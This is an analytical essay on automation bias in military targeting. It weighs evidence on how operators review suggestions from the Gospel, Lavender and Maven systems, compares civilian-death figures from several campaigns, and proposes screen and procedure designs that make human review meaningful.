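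The object a person carried affected the cadets' accuracy much more than the labels did. In one set of clips the object was either a rifle or a camera, and cadets decided correctly far less often when it was a camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the clearer footage cadets were correct about 93% of the time for the rifle and 29% for the camera, which would mean they shot most of the people holding cameras. A correct label might have prevented some of those errors, but the published analysis averages the labels' effect over both kinds of clip, so a benefit in the camera clips could have gone unnoticed.

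People may also accept a machine's facts while rejecting its moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military dilemmas, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another considered the AI useful for intelligence but not for advice. If operators think the same way, they might accept a program's count of passengers at the rail station and still reject its judgment that six casualties are acceptable. It would be misleading to call this sensible distinction algorithm aversion.

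In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied what makes senior American officers trust military AI. In October 2023, officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges rated imaginary systems in a conjoint experiment, which varies several features at random to measure how much each one matters. The highest level of civilian deaths reduced trust by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest precision raised it by 0.11, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09.

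The officers evidently cared about civilian deaths when the description included the number expected. An operator has to estimate that number, often with help from the same software. The officers also received no advice to follow or reject, and what people say about AI may not reliably predict how they use it. At West Point, beliefs about AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

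In the case Sharkey cites, American Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war in 2003 after the system misclassified both. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that in some of that year's Patriot friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified target. This looks like the error in the experiments, in which someone accepts wrong advice they could have refused.

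But the operators were largely doing what the Army had taught them. Its guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said its training emphasised rote drills over judgement. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including displays, software and operating procedures that did not suit the mission. If an army instructs people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, testing individual operators for automation bias will miss much of the problem.

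The USS Vincennes's attack on Iran Air Flight 655, which killed nearly 300 people, is often cited, including in *What is Human in Judgment?*, as a case of people rejecting a correct output. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew reported a descending military one.

The case is weak evidence that the crew distrusted the machine. Kahn and colleagues write only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, and people cannot reject something they have not taken in. Cummings's criticism of the altitude display also suggests misreading more than distrust. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The case does show that correct information can go unused under stress.

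### When the advice is about civilians

When an operator is considering a single target, wrongly believing that civilians are present seems much less harmful than wrongly believing that they are absent, since the first error may lose a military advantage and the second may kill civilians. But when the operator is choosing between targets, a false warning about civilians can also hurt people, because it can move the attack to a more harmful target.

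In the invented case, attacking the road bridge is expected to cause 1.2 casualties and attacking the station 6.2. Suppose ten people may be camping beside the bridge, and an attack would hurt them all. If they are there, the expected toll there rises to 11.2 and the station becomes the least-harm option, provided that attacking it is still proportionate. The operator can go wrong in four ways.

| Software's report | Truth | Operator's response | Target attacked | Extra expected casualties |
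|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campers | Ten campers | Believes it | Bridge | 5 |
| Ten campers | Ten campers | Dismisses it | Bridge | 5 |
| Ten campers | No campers | Believes it | Station | 5 |
| No campers | No campers | Dismisses it | Station | 5 |

Believing a wrong report and dismissing a right one each cause five extra casualties, whichever target the report points to. The two mistakes are equally harmful only because of the numbers chosen here. With 20 campers, wrongly attacking the bridge would cause 15 extra casualties, while wrongly attacking the station would still cause five. If there is time for someone to check beside the bridge, the operator may not have to decide whether to believe the report.

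The software may also report nothing about campers because nobody set it up to look for them. An operator who then assumes that nobody is there makes a kind of error that the aircraft and drone experiments did not test. Some Central Command staff reportedly made a similar assumption before the Minab strike, expecting Maven to flag stale intelligence.

Training can teach people what to assume when information is missing. Kahn and colleagues quote a US Navy manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown, on what to do when time is short and an aircraft does not return the correct identification signal: "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." Additional Protocol I requires the opposite presumption, that a person is a civilian when there is doubt.

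## What wartime use shows about human review of suggested targets

In the experiments, researchers knew which advice was wrong and could count how often people followed it. Armed forces rarely publish what their software suggested, what the operator did with the suggestion, or who was in the targeted building. The evidence from recent wars comes from officers who talked to journalists, official statements, and groups that count the dead. Most of it concerns Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems and the American Maven system.

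### What Gospel, Lavender and Maven do

Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other physical objects that may have links to an armed group. Israel first used it in operations in 2021. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the Israeli military (IDF, 2024) describes it as a tool that combines separate data sets and points analysts to objects worth investigating. According to The Conversation, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that it generates targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory".

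The IDF calls Lavender a database that organises and cross-references intelligence about members of armed groups in Gaza. In April 2024, however, +972 and its Hebrew sister publication Local Call reported that Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 and at one stage had marked 37,000 of them as suspected militants, according to a summary in Fortune (2024). A third program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly followed the people Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they went home, which is when their relatives were most likely to be nearby.

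*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the two main parts of Maven. Computer vision detects vehicles, people and other objects in drone video and satellite images. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines those detections with radar and other data on one screen, which staff use to find and choose targets.

Maven's main attraction is speed. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then headed the American agency that runs Project Maven, claimed a 20-person team using the software had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also claimed that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, though Whitworth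 doesn't seem to have said that a team of that size handled so many.

### Twenty seconds for each name

The best-known evidence about human review comes from Israeli intelligence officers who anonymously described the first weeks of the Gaza war to +972. According to the central passage, reproduced in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why the program had chosen someone or look at the underlying intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. Another, identified as B. in Common Dreams, said verification took "just a few seconds".

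UPI (2024) repeats a similar account from The Guardian, in which an officer spent 20 seconds on each of dozens of targets. The officer claimed to have "zero added-value as a human", apart from giving a stamp of approval. But +972 had shared its accounts with The Guardian before publication, and the other outlets mostly repeated them, so the reports amount to one body of testimony. Fortune could not verify that testimony.

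Twenty seconds can be enough time to reject a wrong suggestion. The West Point cadets had ten seconds to identify an aircraft and usually resisted wrong advice, but they could compare the wings with a guide. Nobody can tell from a name, a photograph or a voice whether a man belongs to an armed group. To check this, an officer would have to read the intelligence behind the entry, and by these accounts the army did not require that.

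Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At an hour each, it would take 185 people the same five weeks. That is a large but feasible burden for an army of Israel's size, and the army could also have checked fewer names and attacked fewer people. An Israeli source quoted in The Conversation called human review of every machine-suggested target "not feasible at all", which may be true when a system adds hundreds of names a day to a small team's work.

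The reports put Lavender's accuracy at about 90%. If that means nine in ten were right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. The sources also said the army allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative it attacked. According to the investigation's text in the AI Incident Database, the army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths for one commander, and software miscounted the civilians in the buildings.

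Suppose an attack on a junior operative was expected to kill 15 bystanders. If the target was misidentified, the attack would kill only one more civilian, but all 16 deaths would bring no military advantage. If one name in ten was wrong and the army attacked without further checks, this would have happened in about one such attack in ten. The estimate depends on figures from unnamed sources, and the error rate among the people the army attacked could have been higher or lower.

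### What the Israeli military says

The IDF says it is completely false that these systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike in breach of international law. According to its statement, a trained analyst must independently examine the basis for the software's suggestion before identifying any target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. Analysts may not rely on Gospel or Lavender alone. A commander then decides whether to attack, and staff must assess the expected harm and advantage of each strike separately, not by category.

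This contradicts the officers on two points. They said they did not have to examine the intelligence, and they described preset limits on civilian deaths for whole classes of target. The IDF's other assurances less clearly contradict the officers. Shoshani, an IDF spokesman quoted by UPI, said that an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target. Approving a name after 20 seconds would be consistent with that statement.

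A better rebuttal is that the 20-second review was only one stage of the process. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) presents the view of two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who call the use of these tools "a very preliminary" part of targeting. In their account, legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers later analyse the recommendations in a "target room". If the people in that room checked afresh whether each man was a fighter, the brevity of the first review would matter much less. But if they took the identification as settled and discussed only the weapon and the expected harm to bystanders, the first officer's 20-second review was the main human check on who the person was. The IDF has published nothing that shows which happened.

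The officers' and the IDF's accounts could also both be true. The IDF's statement, first published eight months after the war began, describes its rules, while the officers describe what they did in the early weeks. Armies under pressure do not always follow their own procedures. A log of how long analysts spent on each name and how often they rejected one would largely settle the question, but the IDF has not released such a log.

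Later journalists and analysts have not settled the question either. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, the author recalls arguing after the first reports on Gospel that such a model had a limited role. The later reports on Lavender challenged many assumptions and raised further concerns. The article concludes that the evidence suggests Israel used these tools more for speed than for accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the IDF gives them access to the systems.

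### Maven in Syria, Iraq and Iran

Maven's part in an October 2019 attack in Syria became public only after seven years. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha. Shabibi, drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, writes that the software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a farm worker, lost an arm, and the attack killed two friends travelling with him. He said they were going home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim that the attack had harmed civilians, and it never released the results of a second review.

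The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander still had to determine whether the people inside were fighters, during a raid and with most of the surveillance aimed at the compound. Finding something that people have overlooked is useful, but it also creates a decision that nobody would otherwise have had to make, sometimes with very little time.

In another case, the military could not say whether Maven had been involved in a strike that killed a civilian. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that month that Maven had helped to identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The United States later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family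 a letter of condolence.

When Airwars and The Independent asked about the software, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played a part in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target. A military that doesn't know which targets its software suggested can't work out how often its operators accepted a bad suggestion.

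In the 2026 war with Iran, Central Command used Maven among other AI tools. Airwars found that the first days of bombing covered far more sites than any recent American or Israeli campaign. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one about every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target, because staff had prepared much of the list beforehand. The published totals also don't separate the targets Maven suggested from those that staff found in other ways.

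American officials, including Admiral Cooper, answer concerns about such numbers by saying that people make the final decision, but people also made the final decision to attack the school in Minab.

### How safer strikes can lead to more deaths

Suppose an army without the software carries out 10 strikes in a month, each expected to kill two civilians. With the software, its staff find more targets and choose better among them, so it carries out 100 strikes, each expected to kill 0.5 civilians.

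| | Strikes | Expected deaths per strike | Expected deaths in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| With the software | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |

In this example, total civilian deaths rise from 20 to 50 even though each strike kills a quarter as many civilians on average. The total is the number of strikes multiplied by the average deaths per strike, so it rises whenever the number of strikes grows by a larger factor than the deaths per strike fall. At the lower rate, the army could carry out 40 strikes before total deaths exceeded the original 20.

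Deaths per strike fell by 75% while total deaths rose by 150%, so both supporters and critics of the software could cite a true figure. Which figure matters more depends on what the 90 extra strikes achieved. If they destroyed launchers that were firing on towns, they may have saved more civilians than they killed. But if the army attacked those targets mainly because they had become easy to find, the extra deaths are much harder to defend. The proportionality rule doesn't limit the total deaths from 100 attacks if each attack is proportionate.

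Some of the expected improvement per strike will also disappear if the same staff have to check ten times as many suggestions. Ten analysts working an eight-hour day have 80 hours between them, which allows eight hours for each of ten suggestions but only 48 minutes for each of 100.

There is some evidence that Maven produced more targets. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reproduces remarks from The Independent in which Moore said, after the strikes in Iraq and Syria, that the command had "more opportunities to target" than before. Moore was speaking about a period of 60 to 90 days when the region had also become more violent, so the software may not have been the only reason.

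### Somalia before and after Maven

The November 2026 analysis by Airwars and The Intercept, which also appeared as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, tries to measure what happened to civilians after Maven was introduced in Somalia. It compares the two years before December 2017, the introduction date given in Manson's book, with the two years after, using Airwars' record of alleged American strikes, compiled largely from local reports. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures. The rates per strike and the last column are calculated from those figures.

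| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 reflect a rise in deaths per strike. This is worse than the invented example, in which each strike became safer. Deaths per strike would have had to fall to 0.16 to keep the total at 25.

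The increase per strike is uncertain because the numbers are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31, so chance alone could easily produce the difference between the two periods. A single strike on a crowded place could also noticeably change the deaths per strike.

The counts have limits. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary of the whole campaign, lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths that the American military confirmed or that Airwars graded as "fair". A "fair" grade means that at least two credible sources reported the deaths and American forces were probably active nearby. The American military had confirmed only five deaths. The new analysis counts at least 104 in just four years, so it must include deaths that the summary leaves out, perhaps from weaker reports or later research.

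The biggest difficulty is that the rules changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The Intercept (2019) reports that this lifted an Obama-era requirement of near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians, and quotes a retired brigadier general who said the burden of proof for targeting people "changed dramatically". The War Horse reports that commanders also gained more freedom to carry out strikes and raids. The administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

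The looser rules came into force about eight months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes two sets of rules. Comparing only those eight months with the period after December 2017 would remove some of the effect of the rule change, but would leave very few strikes in the earlier period. It would be much better to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules, but the number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified. The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

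Manson also reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Those figures don't apply directly to Somalia, because the developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone video from there, but they suggest that operators needed to check the early software's output closely. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars, so operators there may not have had strict orders to check it.

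Outsiders will find it harder to repeat the comparison with recent data, because the American command for Africa stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the United States had carried out at least that many strikes there in 2026 by the end of November.

### The two campaigns in Yemen

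The United States bombed the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, in two campaigns. The first ran from around the end of 2023 to January 2025 under President Biden. The second, Operation Rough Rider, lasted about seven weeks in the spring of 2025 under President Trump.

Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) counts at least 224 civilians killed in at least 30 incidents during Rough Rider. Airwars' *US Forces in Yemen* counts 25 to 42 civilians killed in ten incidents during Biden's whole term, including any killed in operations against other groups. By these counts, Rough Rider killed at least five times as many civilians in seven weeks as American forces killed in Yemen during Biden's four years in office.

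Other monitors also count more deaths in the second campaign than in the first, but they disagree on the size of the difference. The Yemen Data Project counts 21 deaths in the first and at least 238 in the second. The Yemeni organisation Mwatana for Human Rights, whose field team visited several of the sites, counts five in the first and 208 in the second, according to Costs of War, a research project at Brown University. The Pentagon has accepted 153 deaths from three strikes in Rough Rider, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (2026).

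Deaths per strike are harder to compare because sources count strikes differently. Airwars cites more than 1,000 American strikes in Rough Rider, which gives about 0.2 deaths per strike. The Yemen Data Project counts 339, which gives 0.7. For the first campaign, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites 930 airstrikes, while the Yemen Data Project says there were fewer than Rough Rider's 339. One source may count each bomb and another each raid on a site. Combining one source's strike count with another's death count could make either campaign look several times safer.

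Central Command was already using Maven in February 2024, during the first campaign, so Maven's arrival cannot explain the rise in deaths. Airwars reports that the number of Maven users has more than quadrupled since then, so wider use might have contributed. But the choice of targets explains much of the rise on its own. Yemen Monitor's *Shocking Report* summarises an earlier Airwars analysis, which found that civilian harm in Rough Rider was concentrated in crowded cities such as Sanaa and Saada, whereas under Biden it had mostly occurred in less populated areas.

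The attacks on the Ras Isa oil port and on a detention centre in Saada killed at least 152 people, about two-thirds of the 224 deaths that Airwars counted. Most of those killed at the port worked there. Central Command said it attacked the port to cut off the Houthis' fuel and the money they made from it, and nothing in its statement suggests that anyone mistook the port for something else. A program that labelled every object at Ras Isa correctly would not have prevented those deaths. Someone would have had to reject the target because of the port workers, or find a less harmful way to attack it.

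### The case that the software reduces harm

The IDF argues that its tools make analysts' work more precise and less prone to error by giving them quicker access to relevant, up-to-date intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war. RUSI's article criticizes Israel's use of AI but accepts that AI could improve targeting.

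The reasoning is plausible, because a program that searches other records could find what a tired analyst with 200 files might miss. In the invented case, it could find that a relief agency had rented the warehouse, which would give the operator a strong reason to reject the target. The function that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike could spare civilians in a similar way.

The public evidence for the claim is much weaker than the reasoning. The IDF's statement gives no error rate for analysts with or without the tools, and no figures for civilian deaths avoided. Palantir's reply, as reported, included none of these figures either. Rules that require independent checks suggest that the army recognises the danger, but they don't show that the checks work.

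Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but the same data could hardly have shown a benefit if there had been one. The Somalia figures are good evidence that civilians were in more danger after 2017, but they do little to separate the software's effect from that of other changes. If Maven had prevented ten deaths while looser rules caused 60 more, Airwars would have recorded only the net increase of 50.

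An army could test the claim without endangering anyone by using several hundred old target files where later investigation established what the building was. Half of its analysts would review the files with the software and half with the usual tools, and the army would count how many civilian buildings each group approved. It could then repeat the test with 20 seconds per file.

### Whether operators compared the alternatives

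None of the public accounts from Gaza, Iran, Somalia or Yemen shows an operator comparing two suggested targets of similar military value and choosing the one where a strike was expected to harm fewer civilians. Such comparisons may take place in classified planning. The IDF says its procedures include feasible precautions, which could include such comparisons, but it describes assessing one strike at a time. American officials talk about speed and who makes the final decision.

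The Gaza officers describe a process that was less like comparing targets. They approved or rejected names one at a time, and a preset limit on civilian deaths would have let them approve an attack without asking whether another would do less harm. If the army wanted to attack everyone on the list, the officers also didn't have to choose between targets. The less harmful alternative would usually have been to attack the same man somewhere else, but an alert that he had just gone home to his family encouraged officers to attack him there.

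At Ras Isa, planners may have had a choice of targets. If the purpose was to stop fuel and revenue from reaching the Houthis, they could have looked for another point in the supply chain with fewer people around it, or for an hour when fewer staff were at work. In its public statement, Central Command gave the purpose of the attack but didn't say whether planners had looked for such alternatives.

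## Designing the screen and the procedure for a real choice

A better screen would set targets of similar value side by side and show what an attack on each would probably do to civilians. Armed forces have published very little on whether such designs work, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, hiring and mock court cases, where it is also thin. In *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, Jacomuzzi, Alioto and Magni (2026) examined ten earlier reviews, six of them about healthcare, and found that the reviews did little to bring together tests of the remedies they discussed.

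According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), some remedies make people weigh the evidence themselves, while others help them judge how reliable the system is.

### The order of the list

The simplest change is to stop sorting targets by military value. An unranked list contains no recommendation, but some target still has to come first, so the software could shuffle the order for each reviewer. An unranked list also takes longer to read, and an operator can compare four options this way but not 300.

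Sorting by expected harm would put the minor crossing first, although losing it delays supplies only half as long as losing the road bridge. Sorting this way would also favour unverified buildings with few people inside. It seems better to remove unverified targets, group the rest by the advantage they offer, and sort by harm only within each group. This requires somebody to state the purpose of the attack before the software draws up the list.

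None of the targeting experiments compared these orders. The nearest evidence comes from hiring. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes one in which 93 people chose between job candidates. People who saw a single matching score spent less time exploring the information than people who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality, but the quality of the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. This is a modest reason to keep delay, harm and doubt in separate columns.

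### Evidence before any recommendation

Operators who have to record their own judgement before they see the recommendation can't simply adopt it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people who read witness statements and rated a defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. When the AI's assessment was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first.

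Most of that advantage disappeared once the people who had judged first also saw the wrong assessment. 43.2% of them then gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Few people in either group adopted the AI's answer outright, and nearly half settled on "medium". On a targeting screen, a "medium" answer should count as doubt, and the target should go back for verification.

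People who judge before seeing the AI's assessments also miss its advice when it is right. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of people who had seen its assessments judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not.

Professionals may ignore advice that comes after they have made a judgment. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays of dogs with the help of an AI that was more accurate than they were. Those who had to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice changed only 5% of the diagnoses the AI disagreed with. The table shows accuracy for the findings on which experts were most likely to agree.

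| | Saw the AI's answer at once | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Deciding first raised accuracy by four points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. If those small differences are real, the method improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The veterinary AI was wrong far less often than that. But in the earlier example of 10,000 sites, 52% of the program's flags were wrong, so deciding first could well improve accuracy there. It took the radiologists no extra time, as both groups spent a little over three minutes on each image.

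A milder approach is to help people weigh the possible answers without recommending one. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who had this support took 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 for those who received a recommendation, and were no more accurate. However, the recommendation lowered the amount of evidence people needed before giving a positive answer. In targeting, a shift like that would mean more approvals without better judgement. The extra 20 seconds would add about five and a half hours to 1,000 decisions.

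Researchers call measures that interrupt automatic acceptance "cognitive forcing". *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises the evidence as favourable for single decisions but dependent on context. Three such measures failed to reduce bias among 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among those who do not enjoy demanding thought. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several on AI-written plans, and most of the differences in overreliance were not statistically significant. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can use up scarce time, become a formality, or make people more committed to a mistaken first view. The behaviour of the radiologists who hardly ever changed their minds is consistent with that last danger.

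### Explanations and sources

Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations of a system's suggestions often make the system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Very technical explanations can increase misplaced trust, and so can very simple ones, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only a prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations increased their reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

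Explanations can help when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Links to sources may help more. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources encouraged people to accept right ones and reject wrong ones.

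For the warehouse, the sentence "this building has the features of an ammunition store" sounds convincing but is hard to check. A link to the newest picture would show the operator within seconds that the picture is three years old. The software would still choose which sources to display, so the screen should also include the best evidence against the listing. Some sources may be too secret for the operator to open, so somebody with access has to check them.

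### Ranges, dates and track records

Showing casualty estimates as a range instead of a single figure lets the operator see how uncertain they are. A note on what drives the range helps the operator decide what to find out. These additions clutter the screen, and someone who wants to attack may quote the lower end of the range.

For each target, the screen should show when the newest picture was taken and when a person last compared the label with a picture. The second date would have been the more useful warning about the school in Minab, because the imagery was reportedly old but recent enough to show the wall.

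Operators also need to know how often the system has been right in similar places. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a program that Catalan prisons use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Only 18% of the people it rates as high risk go on to reoffend, yet officials disagree with its ratings just 3.2% of the time. Many of its ratings may be correct low-risk ones, so the officials are not necessarily wrong to agree so often. But the program does not display the 18% figure, so they cannot see which kind of rating to doubt.

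If nobody has compared the machine's confidence scores with results, the screen should show "reliability unknown" instead of a percentage, because a raw score doesn't establish how reliable a suggestion is.

### Refusing, waiting and seeing what the software left out

RisCanvi's users get two buttons, one to confirm the program's assessment and one to modify it, so they never have to state a judgement of their own. A targeting screen built this way would make approval the easiest choice. "None of these" and "wait" should take no more clicks than choosing a target, and should appear even when the software reports very high confidence.

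Good reasons to refuse may not be in the software's data. In British targeting, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. The article's hypothetical example is an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also in secret ceasefire talks, which his death would almost certainly end.

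Operators might choose "wait" to avoid deciding, so they should have to enter what new information would settle the matter and when it should arrive. In the invented case, that might be a report by tonight on who uses the warehouse.

The screen should also show what the software removed. War on the Rocks uses the term "triage trap" for software that determines which options a commander sees. A short summary could read "46 options removed: 30 on the no-strike list, 12 below the value threshold, 4 out of reach". If the 12 included stretches of railway outside the town, the operator could ask for them back, but nobody should be able to restore a hospital from the no-strike list this way. Operators would not read long lists of exclusions, so the summary should expand only the groups that might contain a real alternative.

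These proposals rest on reasoning from how the software works. The experiments on advice do not test them.

### Warnings that people ignore

An operator who learns to doubt the software may also dismiss its warnings about civilians. Frequent false alarms make this worse. If 95 of every 100 warnings are false, someone who dismisses them all is right 95 times and misses the civilians in the other five cases. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing measures made automation bias worse, including through "alert fatigue" among physicians.

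More alerts may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues recount that in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several warnings to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and added more prominent alerts through a software update. Four months later the American road safety regulator opened an investigation that covered the update.

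A warning about civilians should be specific enough to check, such as "ten people in tents on the east bank, seen at 06:10 today". It should appear with the first evidence, even though the recommendation is hidden at that point, because it is a fact for the operator to weigh. The radiologists hardly ever revised a decision once they had made it, so an operator who learned about the tents only after choosing the bridge might also stick with that choice.

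The screen could suspend an attack automatically until someone answers the warning. But a false warning could shift the attack to the rail station, where it would do more harm, so someone should quickly check the east bank before anyone changes the target. The screen should also show which areas nobody has checked for civilians.

### The invented list redrawn

A better version of the original screen would open with the purpose, "delay supplies to the front before the battle expected in a week", and continue as follows. The ranges below are invented.

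| Option | Evidence of military use | Expected civilian casualties | Delay to supplies | Still to find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road bridge | Army lorries day and night, pictures from this week | 1.2 (range 0–5) | Six days | Is anyone camping beside it? |
| Rail station, after the last passenger train | Army freight wagons, pictures from this week | 2.2 (about 40 if a late train is there) | Six days | Has the last train left? |
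| Minor crossing | Lorries carrying fuses, seen this week | 0.2 (range 0–2) | Three days | Would three days be enough? |
| Railway track outside the town | Checks under way | No estimate yet | Probably six days | Who lives or works nearby? |
| Wait | – | None from an attack today | None yet | What would we learn, and by when? |
| None of these | – | None from an attack | None | What is the reason? |
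| Held back: warehouse | Label says "ammunition store", newest picture three years old | Withheld until verified | Not compared | Who uses the building now? |

The two verified options that offer a six-day delay now appear side by side, with the less harmful one first. The station is listed at its quieter hour, which makes the comparison fair. The warehouse has no casualty figure, because its original estimate of 0.5 would make an unverified building look like the safe choice. The bridge also needs a note that ambulances would depend on the minor crossing afterwards, since attacking both crossings would do more harm than the sum of their separate figures.

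This screen takes longer to read than a list of four names, and somebody has to fill in every cell. It would suit a planned attack much better than a decision a crew has to make in seconds.

### A second reviewer who has not seen the recommendation

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses an arrangement in which a person and a program judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. If each person is right with probability *p* and the program with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, the arrangement is right with probability

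*pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*qp*

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the program are both right. The others cover cases in which only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. If people are right 80% of the time and the program is right 90% of the time, the method is right 92.8% of the time, better than either alone, and the second person reviews only 26% of cases. The method does less well when the program is far better than the people. At 70% and 95%, it is right 88.9% of the time, so following the program would be more accurate.

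Hiding the program's recommendation from reviewers is difficult in targeting. The program has recommended everything on the list, so a reviewer who knows where the files came from knows the recommendation. To hide it, staff would have to mix in sites that the program did not flag. If one file in five were for an unflagged site, reviewers would have 25% more files to review.

If one careful reviewer thinks a building is a school, there is doubt, and the target should go back for verification rather than be decided by majority vote. Suppose two reviewers must both approve each of the 376 flags in the earlier example. Each independently catches half of the 196 wrong flags and mistakenly rejects a tenth of the 180 right ones. After one review, 162 right flags and 98 wrong ones remain. After the second, about 146 right and 49 wrong remain, so the second review spares 49 civilian sites and loses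 about 16 real targets. It would spare far fewer sites if both reviewers relied on the same outdated picture.

Even senior people need the recommendation hidden from them. In a mammogram study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

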